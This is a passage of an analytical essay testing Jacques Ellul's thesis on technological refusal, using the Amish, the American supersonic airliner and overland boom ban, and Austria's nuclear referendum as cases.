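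This explains well why a village or a craftsman found it harder to refuse a technology, but it explains poorly why a whole country could not, because the same changes made the state far stronger. A modern government can inspect factories and trace imports, whereas the shoguns failed to stop one of their own lords from making guns. Ellul could argue instead that competition between states forces them to adopt technology, but then the loss of guilds and taboos would matter much less.

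### Which reading survives

The old cases give little support to the idea that only pre-modern societies could refuse a technology. Most of them turn out not to be refusals, and in Japan the restraint came from a strong government guarding its position, as modern governments can also do. Only a refusal by a modern society that meets all five of Ellul's conditions would refute the idea outright. A traditional religious community inside a modern state, such as the Amish, would be a weaker test, since Ellul could call it a survival from before the change.

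The claim that only pre-modern societies refused technology has to be tested against modern cases. One modern refusal that met the five criteria would disprove it.

Isolation is the best of these explanations, although it rests largely on Japan and needs rewording. Japanese villagers and their lords lived side by side and still did not shoot at each other, and the Ottomans went without printing presses while neighbouring countries had many. Distance from other people mattered less than whether a rival could gain by adopting what the refuser gave up, and whether some authority could stop him. Under the crossbow ban, rivals could gain by using the weapon and no authority could stop them. The shoguns' freeze on gun design lasted until 1853 because no foreign power had come to exploit it before then.

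In this form, the reading can also apply to modern societies. A modern country can be in the same position if its rivals would gain little from the technology, or if an agreement binds them too. The harder case for the theory would be a country with open borders that still refuses the technology a generation after its rivals adopted it and visibly gained from it.

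## How do the Amish choose their technologies, and does it refute the theory?

The Amish are a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy, keep their houses off the electricity grid and leave school at about fourteen. They descend from the Anabaptists, sixteenth-century Protestants who baptised only adults, and take their name from Jakob Ammann, who led a stricter party in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. They test Ellul's theory better than Tokugawa Japan does, because their neighbours own almost everything the Amish refuse.

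The best-known Amish refusals are modern, which counts against treating the Amish, as Ellul could, as a survival from before the eighteenth century. According to Peaceful Societies, a university website that summarises research on such groups, rural Amish people used much the same equipment as other farmers until about a hundred years ago. They began to review inventions one by one when cars, mains power and household appliances spread. Their churches therefore made these decisions in an industrial country, about devices that members could have bought and in some cases already had.

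### How a church decides

Each Amish church district, a congregation of roughly 20 to 40 households that worships in members' homes, makes its own decisions about technology. A bishop, two ministers and a deacon lead the district, and no national headquarters oversees them. Each district has its own *Ordnung* (German for "order"), a set of rules on dress, leisure and technology that members learn by practice and word of mouth and rarely write down. The Old Order Amish, the main traditional branch, forbid members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, or to take electricity from public lines, according to *Regulations*, a guide from the Young Center, a research institute at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania.

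People promise to keep the Ordnung for life when they are baptised, usually between the ages of 18 and 22. The rules can still change, and a change usually starts with somebody trying something. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, describes the usual process in The Technium's *Amish Hackers*. A keen member asks his bishop if he can try a new device. The bishop agrees, on condition that the man will give it up if the church decides it is doing harm. His family, neighbours and ministers then watch what happens, sometimes for years.

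The Ordnung contains little about anything new, so some members experiment where it sets no rule, without asking first. The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, gives the example of a district that reaffirms its ban on telephones in the house without specifying how far from the house a telephone must be. Leaders may also put off a ruling until they have seen how a device works out in another district, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*

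Everybody watches for the effect on other people. One minister explained that his church tries to find out how an invention will affect its members "as a people, as a community, as a church". Credit cards went through the whole process. Some Amish people got them, probably for business at first. Over time, the bishops noticed that farmers were falling into debt and that their relatives had to rescue them. The elders then ruled against the cards.

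Nolt, who wrote the standard work *The Amish* (2013) with the sociologist Donald Kraybill and the anthropologist Karen Johnson-Weiner, describes the bishops' power more carefully than Kelly, who writes as if they decide. A bishop can't decide for the church, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. But the bishop controls the agenda, so he can delay approval of a new technology or fail to notice it while it spreads.

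The Amish formally review the Ordnung twice a year, at a council meeting about two weeks before the spring and autumn communion services. Members confess their faults and reaffirm the rules. According to the Young Center's *Religious Rituals*, a congregation holds communion only when it is "at peace", with all members in harmony. An unsettled quarrel about telephones can therefore delay the most important service of the season. This gives a determined minority a good deal of power and favours existing rules, since people who disagree about a change can still agree to leave things as they were.

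The Young Center's *Church Discipline* describes what happens to a member who breaks the rules. Leaders first try persuasion, then a temporary probation. If the member still refuses to confess, the congregation may vote to excommunicate them. Other members then usually shun the offender, refusing to accept rides or goods from them or eat at the same table. Anyone who confesses and reforms can come back. None of this applies to people who leave before baptism, and some communities let unbaptised teenagers own things they must give up when they join.

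### Owning and using

Many Amish people ride in cars but are not allowed to own them. A shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights and go home to gas lamps. Nolt finds a consistent concern behind these practices, which outsiders tend to call hypocrisy. Amish churches fear that most devices make a person independent of everyone else. A car owner can leave at any moment without consulting anyone, while someone who has to ask for a ride gives up control and owes somebody a favour.

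The rules also depend on the place. Schools are the strictest, with little more than a clock, a stove and a hand pump. Homes come next, because children grow up and the congregation worships there. Barns, workshops and distant building sites are looser. The same principle lets a company operate well outside the Ordnung if non-Amish partners hold 51 per cent of it. That looks more like a way round the rules than an application of them, although the Amish partner has given up control.

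### The telephone

Fourteen telephone companies started in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, between 1898 and 1912. They offered market prices, weather reports and emergency help to farmers, some of whom had already built their own lines, a few along barbed-wire fences. Diane Zimmerman Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, found that the Amish understood the practical benefits but objected to what the telephone did to conversation. They thought of faith as *Gelassenheit*, yielding to God and to the community, and practised it largely face to face, by visiting, working and worshipping in one another's homes.

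Some Amish families had telephones. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* reproduces an Amish man's account of two women who gossiped about a third over a shared line while she listened in. The quarrel reached the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that members had better do without telephones. Some members gave theirs up, but others refused. In 1910 the church split and lost a fifth of its members. Nobody can say how many left because of the telephone, since the account's writer supposed there were other issues, and those who left put more weight on a dispute about shunning.

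The Old Order Mennonites, a closely related group in the same county, made a different decision about the telephone a few years earlier. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning telephones, but the eldest deacon in his district pleaded with him not to split the church. In 1907 Martin banned telephones for clergy and let everyone else keep them. If people adopted useful devices automatically, both groups should have kept their telephones. Religious values don't explain the difference well either, because the two groups had nearly the same ones. The difference seems to have depended on how much each group's leaders were prepared to lose.

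The Amish ban covered telephones in the house. Families soon put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes, and business owners later moved their telephones closer to the workshop. Some still advertise that the best time to call is between 6.30 and 7 in the morning, when the owner is next to the telephone. Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?* reports that the Lancaster Ordnung has kept its ban on home telephones since 1910, even though telephones have gradually moved closer to the house.

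### Mains electricity and its substitutes

Most Amish groups forbid power from public lines but allow batteries. The Young Center's *Technology* (2013) explains that battery power is local, easier to control and independent of the outside world. Nolt adds that a house with sockets in every room has an unlimited supply, so the family has in effect agreed to new appliances before considering any of them. Without the grid, a family has to arrange power separately for each thing it wants, such as propane for the refrigerator or a battery for the clock. Each time, someone can ask whether the thing is worth having.

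Workshops need more power than batteries can conveniently supply. In a furniture factory that Kelly visited, a diesel engine drove a compressor that filled a large tank with air, and pipes and hoses carried the air to saws, sanders and drills. Amish mechanics buy ordinary electric tools and replace the motors with air-driven ones. The system later spread from workshops to homes, where it runs blenders and sewing machines.

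Compressed air is a wasteful way to deliver power. A typical system may turn only 10 to 15 per cent of its input energy into useful work at the tool. The tinkerers Kelly met insisted that air motors last longer, which may be true, but they would hardly have gone to such trouble if they could have plugged the tools in. Compressed air appeals to the churches because of what it can't do. A minister quoted by Jameson Wetmore (2007) in *Amish Technology* observed that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television with an air compressor. Wetmore argued that the Amish choose devices that reinforce their values as well as devices that do no harm.

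Inverters and solar panels make this kind of control harder. An inverter turns battery power into the 110-volt current that Americans get from the grid, so it can run a television or a computer as easily as an adding machine. A church that permits inverters has to rely on rules about each appliance, because the power supply no longer excludes any of them. Solar panels address one of the original objections, the tie to the power company, but not the other, that people with plenty of power at home are tempted to fill the house with appliances.

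### The car

Amish churches ruled against owning cars when cars were new. They had noticed that drivers left the community to shop and see the sights instead of visiting relatives and the sick. Buggies all travel at 10 or 12 miles an hour and look much alike, so nobody can get very far or show off in one. A bishop told Nolt that people have limits and have to stop when the horse gets tired. Churches that permit tractors may insist on steel wheels, which make the tractors useless as cars.

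Amish people hire cars. Kelly watched a stream of vans carry bearded men to work past a school where the children had parked their scooters. There seem to be no good figures on how many miles the Amish travel this way, but anyone who works away from home depends on hired cars.

No Amish church has ever accepted the car, but this is partly a matter of definition, because researchers count as Amish only those groups that forbid car ownership. The count therefore leaves out any church that starts to allow it, as well as the people who left the Lancaster church in 1910, who now drive. The number of people who still do without cars is a fairer measure of whether the refusal has lasted, and that number has risen enormously.

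### How far the churches differ

Some Amish churches forbid indoor plumbing, linoleum floors and riding in cars, while in others the houses look like non-Amish houses inside and members use tractors as vehicles, according to Amish America's *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules*. The Swartzentruber Amish, one of the strictest groups, will not speak into a telephone, and in upstate New York they ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them. Among the Amish around Shipshewana, Indiana, mobile phones had been common for at least a decade by 2015.

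Ellul thought that technique eliminates such variety because everyone converges on the one best means. Amish districts watch one another mostly to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere and to stay on good terms. In this they are more like the smiths who made nine forms of the same Swiss sword than like engineers.

### Smartphones, e-bikes and chatbots

The smartphone is currently the hardest case. Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, on sites that had no landlines yet, and many churches might have accepted them as a variation on the business telephone. Then phones gained text messaging, cameras and, after 2007, fast internet access. In 2014, an Amish businessman who had given up his own phone told young people in Lancaster that the phone's real danger was privacy. He argued that people can't make good choices alone, and a phone lets them make choices nobody else sees.

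By 2015 Nolt had found church districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania whose members had given up their mobile phones. They replaced them with a box that connects a cordless handset to the wireless network, with no texts, video or data. Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a similar device in a settlement that sent out about 100 building crews a day. Its makers mounted it in a plywood box and deliberately made it awkward to carry, so that the crew would share it and hear one another's calls.

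Ems also repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones despite their church's rule against them, including a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account. She interprets this as freedom to adapt under the informal supervision of family and church. That may be right for tools that neighbours can see, but it is less convincing for smartphones, because the objection to them was that nobody can supervise what people do with them.

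Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who makes computers without internet access for the Amish and similar groups, takes a harsher view. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), he said that the Lancaster Amish had found "loopholes" for smartphones, that their leaders were working through the problem, and that he was "pretty sure there is going to be a big split". He is not neutral, since he sells the alternative, but he has watched these churches for two decades. Some banned his machine because it was too much like a real computer. More often, communities started with it, wanted more programs than he would allow, built their own versions and gradually moved on to the internet.

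Many Amish people in Holmes County, Ohio, and in parts of Indiana have taken up electric bicycles since the late 2010s, often charging them with solar panels. Lancaster churches, which traditionally preferred scooters even to ordinary bicycles, have been more reluctant. Nobody seems to have published a count. A standard American e-bike assists the rider up to 20 miles an hour, nearly twice the speed of a buggy, so it weakens the limit on travel distance that the Amish refused the car partly to preserve.

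In May 2026 Erik German reported in *New York* magazine that some Old Order Amish in Holmes County were using AI tools. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells one of the stories. Lewis Wengerd needed to research an excavating machine, but he had no computer nearby and his church bans smartphones. He used his flip phone to call a number that connects callers to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which answers in a synthetic voice.

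Amish rules mostly concern visible things, such as a wire running to a house or a rubber tyre. Calling a chatbot on an ordinary telephone breaks none of them. But Amish trials normally begin this way, with a few enthusiasts trying something out, so it is too early to say that these churches have accepted AI.

### A growing people with fewer farmers

The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates the Amish population of North America, including children, at 421,200 in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. In 1900 it was perhaps 6,000. The Young Center says the population doubles about every 20 years. The growth of 32 per cent since 2017 implies a doubling time of 22 years, and the latest year's growth of 2.5 per cent implies 28 years, though a single year's estimate is a poor guide.

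Almost all of the growth comes from births. Families have five or more children on average, and 85 per cent or more of the children join the church. If 85 per cent of five children join, there are 4.25 new members for every two parents, so the population roughly doubles in a generation. With families of that size, it would grow even if only half the children joined. Growth alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the Amish like their rules.

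The 85 per cent figure is more informative, because young people decide when they are old enough to have seen how their neighbours live. But someone with eight years of schooling, whose friends and relatives are nearly all Amish, gives up a great deal by leaving.

A farming people that doubles every generation needs twice as much land. Some families move away to find it. The Amish founded 43 settlements in the year to June 2026, and no settlement dissolved. Many others have gone into carpentry, construction and shopkeeping, and farmers are now a minority in the largest settlements. Michigan Public (2013) gave this shift as one reason the Amish were adopting technology faster than before. Hoover told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his people want small businesses of their own because they fear the influence of working all day in a big factory, but that running a business without the internet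 keeps getting harder.

Large Amish families use up the land, people without land start businesses, and businesses need telephones and then computers. This closely resembles Ellul's story of the kitchen waste grinder, in which each solution creates the next problem. But the Amish have interrupted the sequence at several points, as when they gave up credit cards or handed in their mobile phones.

### Judging the refusals

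Cars, telephones and mains power work, and they would benefit the Amish. The best evidence of the benefit is the trouble the Amish take to regain part of it by using hired vans, roadside telephone booths and air-powered blenders.

Amish businesspeople care about costs, but the churches openly rank efficiency below a technology's effect on the community, and efficiency was not their reason for refusing these technologies. The use of compressed air is a clear case of choosing a less efficient method. A defender of Ellul could reply that the Amish have merely found the most efficient way to hold a community together, but the five criteria rule out such a broad definition of efficiency.

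A better version of this reply is that the Amish procedure is itself a technique, since people test devices and judge them by results. This is partly right, but members also give weight to what their grandparents did, and they may keep a rule for the sake of peace even when a better one is available. Kelly found that they often had no logical reason for their policies.

Writers disagree more about how long the refusals have lasted. Kelly sees the Amish as slow adopters, about fifty years behind everyone else. If he is right, they delay technologies rather than refuse them, and Ellul allowed for delays. Kraybill, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*, instead describes them as "negotiating with modernity", which leaves open the possibility that they refuse some technologies permanently.

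The dates support Kraybill. Cars were common on American farms by the 1920s, so a fifty-year lag would have put Amish families in cars by the 1970s. Most farms had mains electricity by the 1950s, and most homes had television soon afterwards, so the same lag would have brought both into Amish houses by about 2010. None of this has happened in Old Order churches. Yet Amish builders took up mobile phones within about a decade of their first sale in America, and the first Amish users of ChatGPT were only a few years behind everybody else. The Amish have adopted some technologies quickly and gone without others for a century, so they do not follow the rest of the country at a fixed lag.

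They also refused these things under real temptation. Giving up home telephones split the Lancaster church. In the 1960s, when dairies began to insist on refrigerated milk tanks, Amish farmers cooled the milk with diesel engines and stayed off the grid. During and after the recession of 2009, when competition for customers sharpened, more Amish businesspeople argued that they could not manage without phones. Through all of this the rule against owning cars changed little, but the rule about telephones has loosened a good deal, and it is too soon to judge the smartphone.

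The Amish refusals do worst on displacement, because neither the car nor grid electricity has been refused completely. A man who goes to work in a hired van every day still depends on motor transport, and compressed air and solar power have partly replaced grid electricity. The van is only a partial replacement for a car, because each trip costs money and has to be booked, which is why the churches tolerate it.

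Television is a better counterexample than either, although it gets less attention. It works, and the Amish would enjoy it. One old man gave Kelly this reason for not having one: "If I had a TV, I'd watch it." The objection has nothing to do with efficiency, and the ban has lasted for more than seventy years. Until smartphones arrived, the Amish had no substitute for television equivalent to the hired van or the telephone booth. This refusal meets all five criteria, at least up to about 2007, and contradicts Ellul's rule that people never forgo a usable device.

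### What the Amish leave to others

The usual objection is that the Amish can refuse technology only because other people don't. They buy diesel engines and solar panels that others designed, sell furniture to customers who come by car, and go to modern hospitals when they are seriously ill. They are pacifists in a country with a very large army. The Amish have so far escaped the defeat that Ellul predicted for people who keep to older means, and they have done well against commercial competitors. But the American state protects them from conquest, the most dangerous kind of competition, and this limits what their example can prove.

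EBSCO's *Amish Culture* mentions that the Amish are also legally exempt from military service under a draft, from having to attend school until sixteen, and from Social Security, the federal pension scheme. Other religious pacifists can claim the military exemption too. The school exemption rests on *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court held that Wisconsin could not compel Amish parents to send their children to school after the eighth grade. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security in 1965 and Amish employees of Amish employers in 1988.

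These exemptions help the churches keep their rules, though they are not about machines. Teenagers who leave school at fourteen spend the years before baptism working among Amish adults, and people without a state pension depend on their relatives and church. The tolerance has limits. The ABA Journal's *Amish family ordered by state appellate court to use electric sewer pump* describes a case in which a divided Pennsylvania court ordered an Old Order family to connect to the town sewer through an electric pump.

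The Amish refute Ellul's rule about usable devices despite this dependence, because the rule has no exception for people whom a state protects. They show much less about whether a whole country could live this way, since a country would have to provide its own hospitals and defence.

### Are the differences "significant"?

In *The Technological System*, Ellul came close to answering the Amish case without mentioning it. He granted that crafts and home music-making had revived in industrial countries, but he thought technique could permit them as luxuries, as a dictator "authorizes some flimsy caprice", because they did not compete with it. In a footnote to that remark (143), he replied to the French sociologist Henri Lefebvre, who had argued that technology makes societies more diverse. Ellul wrote that the system can be total and still allow cultural differences between groups, but that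 these differences "will never be significant".

The comparison with crafts fits the Amish only in part. They sell quilts and furniture to customers who like the idea of handmade things and could buy machine-made ones instead. But someone who buys a hand-woven rug for a centrally heated house has given up nothing, whereas an Amish family without a car or a television has organised its whole life around doing without them.

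Ellul did not define "significant". If he meant that such groups are too small to change the direction of the whole system, he has been right about the Amish so far, since they number about one American in 800. This is the whole-system reply again, and it does not dispute the refusals themselves. If he meant that the differences are superficial, he was wrong. Amish communities differ from their neighbours in how far people travel, how long they go to school, how many children they have and what they do in the evening, and most of these differences depend on their rules about technology.

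He may also have meant that no difference is significant unless it threatens the technical system, in which case the footnote is true by definition and no group could be evidence against it. The fair part of his answer is that the Amish choose only among devices that other people have made. They do little of the research behind new devices and have no say over it, so self-augmentation continues around them at the same speed.

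## Why were supersonic airliners abandoned?

The Amish refuse devices that other people have developed, but in March 1971 the United States Congress stopped one that its own country was still developing, an airliner meant to cruise at nearly three times the speed of sound. Ellul conceded that the case was a very rare exception. Many people remember it as a victory for public protest, but the protesters may only have hastened the end of an aircraft that airlines could not have afforded to run. The two supersonic airliners that did carry passengers, Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, never repaid their cost.

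### The American programme

Competition started the American programme, much as Ellul's theory would predict. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, and in June 1963 Pan Am, the leading American international airline, reserved six. President Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport the next day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, ran the programme and wanted an aircraft that would fly faster and carry more than Concorde.

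Thin, swept-back wings suit supersonic flight but give poor lift at take-off and landing. Boeing designed the 2707 with wings that swung outwards for landing and back for fast flight. The government chose this design at the end of 1966, but it then grew so heavy that it could no longer cross the Atlantic. In October 1968 Boeing replaced the swinging wings with simpler fixed ones. The original 2707 may be the variable-geometry aircraft that Ellul used to illustrate automatism.

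### Eight booms a day

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes shock waves that merge into two, one at the nose and one at the tail. People on the ground hear a crack like thunder, as the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains. The boom follows the aircraft as long as it stays supersonic, along a strip roughly 50 miles wide. A single supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would have disturbed millions of people on the ground.

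The FAA tested whether people would put up with sonic booms in Oklahoma City. From 3 February to 30 July 1964, Air Force jets made about eight booms a day over the city, 1,253 in all. Interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center questioned nearly 3,000 residents three times. The share who thought they could learn to live with eight booms a day fell from about 90 per cent early on to 73 per cent by the end. Residents also made more than 15,000 complaints and nearly 5,000 claims for damage, mostly to glass and plaster. The FAA rejected most of the claims.

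The FAA stressed the 73 per cent who said they could tolerate the booms, while opponents stressed the other 27 per cent, about 135,000 people in a city of half a million. Nobody had decided beforehand how many objectors would be too many. The test conditions favoured the aircraft, since many people in the city worked in aviation and the jets made no booms at night. On the other hand, the booms got stronger over the six months, so the fall in tolerance doesn't show that people grew tired of the same noise.

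### Protest, cost and the votes of 1971

The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. His paperback on the subject sold 150,000 copies, and he persuaded large conservation groups such as the Sierra Club to join in. By the time of the vote, 31 organisations were campaigning together. Some objected to the aircraft itself as well as its noise, because they saw it as technology pursued for its own sake, with public money, for the few people who could afford the fares.

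Scientists also worried that exhaust from a large fleet would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told Congress in March 1971 that this would cause more skin cancer. His argument rested mainly on water vapour. The chemist Harold Johnston published a stronger argument, about nitrogen oxides, only in August, after Congress had voted.

Meanwhile, the economic case had collapsed. In late 1969 the government told Boeing to make the aircraft much quieter around airports, which required heavier engines and a heavier wing. Engineers now expected it to weigh 100,000 pounds more than a Boeing 747, carry two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much to buy. Boeing had developed the 747 with its own money, but it told the government that it no longer planned to produce the supersonic aircraft. Sixteen prominent economists expressed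 doubts about the programme, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, who rarely agreed.

On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner, and six days later the Senate did the same, 51 to 46. In May the House voted to restore the funding. Boeing then said that restarting would cost at least 500 million dollars more, and the Senate again refused.

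Six members changing sides would have reversed the first House vote, so the protests may well have decided it. But the vote was only about money for two prototypes. Even if it had gone the other way, the government would still have needed a manufacturer willing to build the airliner and airlines willing to buy it.

### The two that flew

The British and French governments carried on with Concorde. Britain began to regret the project as costs rose, but its treaty with France had no exit clause. Concorde first flew in 1969 and entered service in 1976. Airlines had once held options on more than 100, but only 14 went into service, all sold to the two national airlines for far less than they had cost to build.

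Concorde worked, but it used a great deal of fuel to carry few people. With all 100 seats full, it burned about 17 litres per passenger for every 100 kilometres, roughly five times as much as a 747-400 of the late 1980s. Passengers and cargo made up about 6 per cent of its weight, against 20 per cent for a 747. The rise in oil prices after 1973 made its fuel consumption a much bigger problem.

British Airways eventually made an operating profit on Concorde by raising fares and concentrating on the London to New York route, though this excludes the cost of developing and buying the aircraft. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris, killing 113 people, and both airlines grounded their fleets. Service resumed in late 2001, during the slump in air travel that followed the September 11 attacks. Air France then decided to stop, which would have left British Airways to pay nearly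 double for maintenance and spare parts. Both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003 for commercial reasons, so the decision can be explained without a theory of refusal.

The Tu-144 is a useful comparison because Soviet citizens could not campaign against it and no ban kept it from flying over land. Aeroflot carried passengers on just 55 flights, between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, in 1977 and 1978. The aircraft needed its afterburners, which used a lot of fuel, throughout supersonic flight, and the cabin was so loud that passengers passed notes to one another. The government ended the programme in 1983. But the Tu-144 was a worse aircraft than Concorde, so we can infer little from its failure about how a good supersonic airliner would have done without public campaigns or overland bans.

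### What the ban did to the market

The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over land in April 1970, almost a year before Congress cancelled the 2707, and made it final in March 1973. *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Scata, 2025), a presentation by an FAA official, cites the reason given then, "inconclusive results of research" on how booms affect the surface environment. The rule banned supersonic speed because regulators could not reliably monitor or control the boom. The FAA now says the rule was meant to protect people from booms, and that it allowed that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

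Several other countries adopted similar rules, and Concorde lost most routes that crossed populated land. It also had to fly to the coast more slowly than it was designed to. The port authority in New York kept it out until late 1977 because of its engine noise. Malaysia's objections to the sonic boom helped close the route to Singapore.

Losing routes raises the cost of each aircraft, because the makers must recover their development spending from fewer sales. Britain and France had spent about £800 million by 1973, which is £4 million per aircraft if they built 200 and £57 million if they built 14. Airlines with fewer routes also use each aircraft less. British Airways had planned to fly its Concordes for 7.5 hours a day, but averaged 2.6 in the early years. The refusal therefore caused some of the poor economics that people later cited as the reason for giving up.

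The overland ban probably did not cause most of Concorde's lost sales. By the end of the 1960s its British manufacturer already expected to lose the land routes, yet it still forecast sales of 200 to 250. A manufacturer's forecast is bound to be optimistic, but something other than the ban must explain the gap between 200 and the eventual 14. When Pan Am dropped its options in January 1973, two months before the ban became final and well before the oil crisis, it said that Concorde had less range, less payload and higher operating costs than the new wide-bodied jets. Those costs included fuel, and the ban had no effect on how much Concorde burned per seat over the Atlantic.

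In the 1990s NASA and the American manufacturers tried to design a 300-seat supersonic airliner that could make money on ocean routes alone, so the ban on sonic booms over land did not affect the design. The programme ended in 1999, mainly because the aircraft could not meet the take-off noise limits expected when it entered service, or match the running costs of ordinary aircraft. Tighter noise limits are also a kind of public refusal, so cost and refusal are hard to separate here too.

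### The ban under challenge

On 6 June 2025, President Trump signed *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, an executive order directing the FAA to repeal the ban on overland supersonic flight within 180 days. In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House (2025) blamed "decades of stifling regulations" for the lack of progress.

That is partly fair, because a rule against speed gives manufacturers no reward for making the boom quieter. But supersonic flight over the oceans was always allowed, and companies could apply for permission to make supersonic test flights over land. The FAA has issued only four such permits, the first in 2003 for a privately built rocket plane. The White House could answer that nobody tests an aircraft they would not be allowed to sell, but this would not explain why no one built a successor to Concorde for the Atlantic.

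The FAA published its proposed rule on 2 July 2026, missing the deadline of 3 December 2025 given in the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Puts US Aviation Technology on Fast Track* (2025). The rule would let airlines fly at any speed over land if the boom's pressure at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, some 18 times the proposed limit.

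Operators would at first meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height. If an aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, this difference bends the shock waves back upwards before they reach the surface, and people below hear at most a low rumble. The pilot needs good weather data and has to keep the speed down, usually to between Mach 1.1 and 1.3. At Mach 1.2, a cruise that now takes five hours would take about three and a half.

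The rule alone would not bring supersonic airliners into service. The FAA does not expect it to prompt any manufacturer to apply for certification, because standards for take-off and landing noise are still to come. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight*, a web page on the plan, gives mid-2027 as the target for finishing both sets of rules. The old ban stays in force until a final rule replaces it.

NASA is working on aircraft that could fly faster than sound without a loud boom. The long, thin shape of its experimental X-59 is meant to stop the shock waves from merging, so that people hear a soft thump. The X-59 first flew supersonic on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026). By the end of October it had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53 (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026).

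These flights have not yet shown how quiet the X-59 is. When it reached Mach 1.4 on 12 June, the boom from an F-15 flying alongside masked the X-59's sound on the ground. GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026) reports that NASA took ownership of the aircraft from Lockheed Martin on 18 November. After acoustic tests over California, NASA plans to fly it over several American communities and survey the residents, repeating the Oklahoma City experiment with a much quieter aircraft. The proposed limit would bar airlines from using such a design if its thump exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot.

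Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, is the best-known of the two manufacturers that the FAA lists as developing supersonic passenger aircraft. Its small test aircraft, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025 and demonstrated Mach cutoff. Boom Supersonic's *Breaking the Sound Barrier Again* uses this to argue for repealing the ban. Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would fly between New York and London in 3 hours 40 minutes, slightly slower than Concorde (Funk, 2026, *Trump Administration Seeks To End 50-Year Ban on Supersonic Flights Over America*). In December 2025 the company announced that it would also sell a version of its engine as a gas turbine for data centres, to help pay for the aircraft. Money still seems to be at least as large an obstacle as the law.

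### Did the refusal only delay the technology?

If Overture enters service, Ellul's defenders can argue that progress in other fields reopened the field of supersonic flight, as he expected. Better weather data and computer models have made Mach cutoff more practical. The executive order's language about restoring American leadership also resembles what supporters of the 2707 said in 1963.

But Americans refused the sonic boom, and the proposed rule would still prohibit it. Aircraft would have to be nearly inaudible from the ground, which would limit them over land to little more than half Concorde's speed. The refusal has therefore delayed supersonic flight, but so far it has kept loud supersonic flight over cities illegal for more than half a century.

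### The cancelled aircraft and the ban

The cancellation of the 2707 does poorly on the five criteria. Concorde proved that a supersonic airliner could work, but Boeing had built only a wooden mock-up of its own. The benefit to Americans was doubtful, given what happened to Concorde, and members of Congress had good commercial reasons to vote no, as well as environmental ones. The decision has lasted, but there has been little temptation to reverse it, since the countries that went ahead lost money. The effort also didn't stop entirely. NASA kept up supersonic research for most of the next three decades, and Americans could still cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound on Concorde.

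The overland ban is a better counterexample. Concorde had the range to fly from New York to Los Angeles, and the ban added hours to every such journey. The government chose quiet over faster travel, so its reason was not efficiency. Only ordinary airliners took the place of the missing flights. In 1979 and 1980 the airline Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas, but kept them below the speed of sound.

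The ban's main weakness as a test of the theory is that there was little temptation to break it. For most of the time it was in force, hardly anyone had an aircraft that could break it, and after 2003 there were no supersonic airliners in service. No rival country grew richer by allowing supersonic flights over its cities. Even so, the ban contradicts Ellul's rule that people never forgo a usable device, and more clearly than the cancelled aircraft he mentioned. It does not show that people refused supersonic travel altogether, because the ocean routes stayed open and airlines left them for lack of profit.

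A harder test will come if Overture or a similar aircraft sells well. Airlines would then have a reason to ask for a limit above 0.11 pounds per square foot, and regulators would have to decide how much noise people on the ground should accept for the sake of faster flights.

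## What do the nuclear power phase-outs show?

Countries that gave up nuclear power were far more tempted to reverse the decision than those that banned overland supersonic flight, because everybody needs electricity and their neighbours kept running reactors. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, while neighbouring Italy has had no working reactors since 1990. If automatism were right, two rich neighbours with access to the same technology should have made much the same choice.

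The term "phase-out" covers several different decisions. Austria built a reactor and never switched it on. Italy, Germany and Taiwan closed reactors that worked. The United States never decided to give up nuclear power, but its utilities stopped ordering new reactors and kept running the ones they had. The American halt probably involved the most money, but it is the weakest example of deliberate refusal, because the cost of new reactors explains much of it.

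### Austria's unused reactor

In 1972 Austria began building a reactor of about 700 megawatts at Zwentendorf, on the Danube north-west of Vienna. By 1978 it was ready to run, but protests had grown and nobody had settled where the waste would go. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who wanted the plant, held a referendum on 5 November 1978 and lost by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million.

The vote alone is poor evidence of what Austrians thought about nuclear power. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives probably voted no to get rid of him. He stayed, and won an absolute majority the next year. Later events are better evidence. Parliament banned nuclear power unanimously that December. In 1980, after oil prices jumped again, more than 400,000 people signed a petition to open the plant, far more than signed the rival petition against opening it, but the ban survived.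 The owners kept the plant in working order until 1985, when a last attempt in parliament to reopen the question failed. The Chernobyl disaster followed a year later, and in 1999 parliament put the ban into constitutional law.

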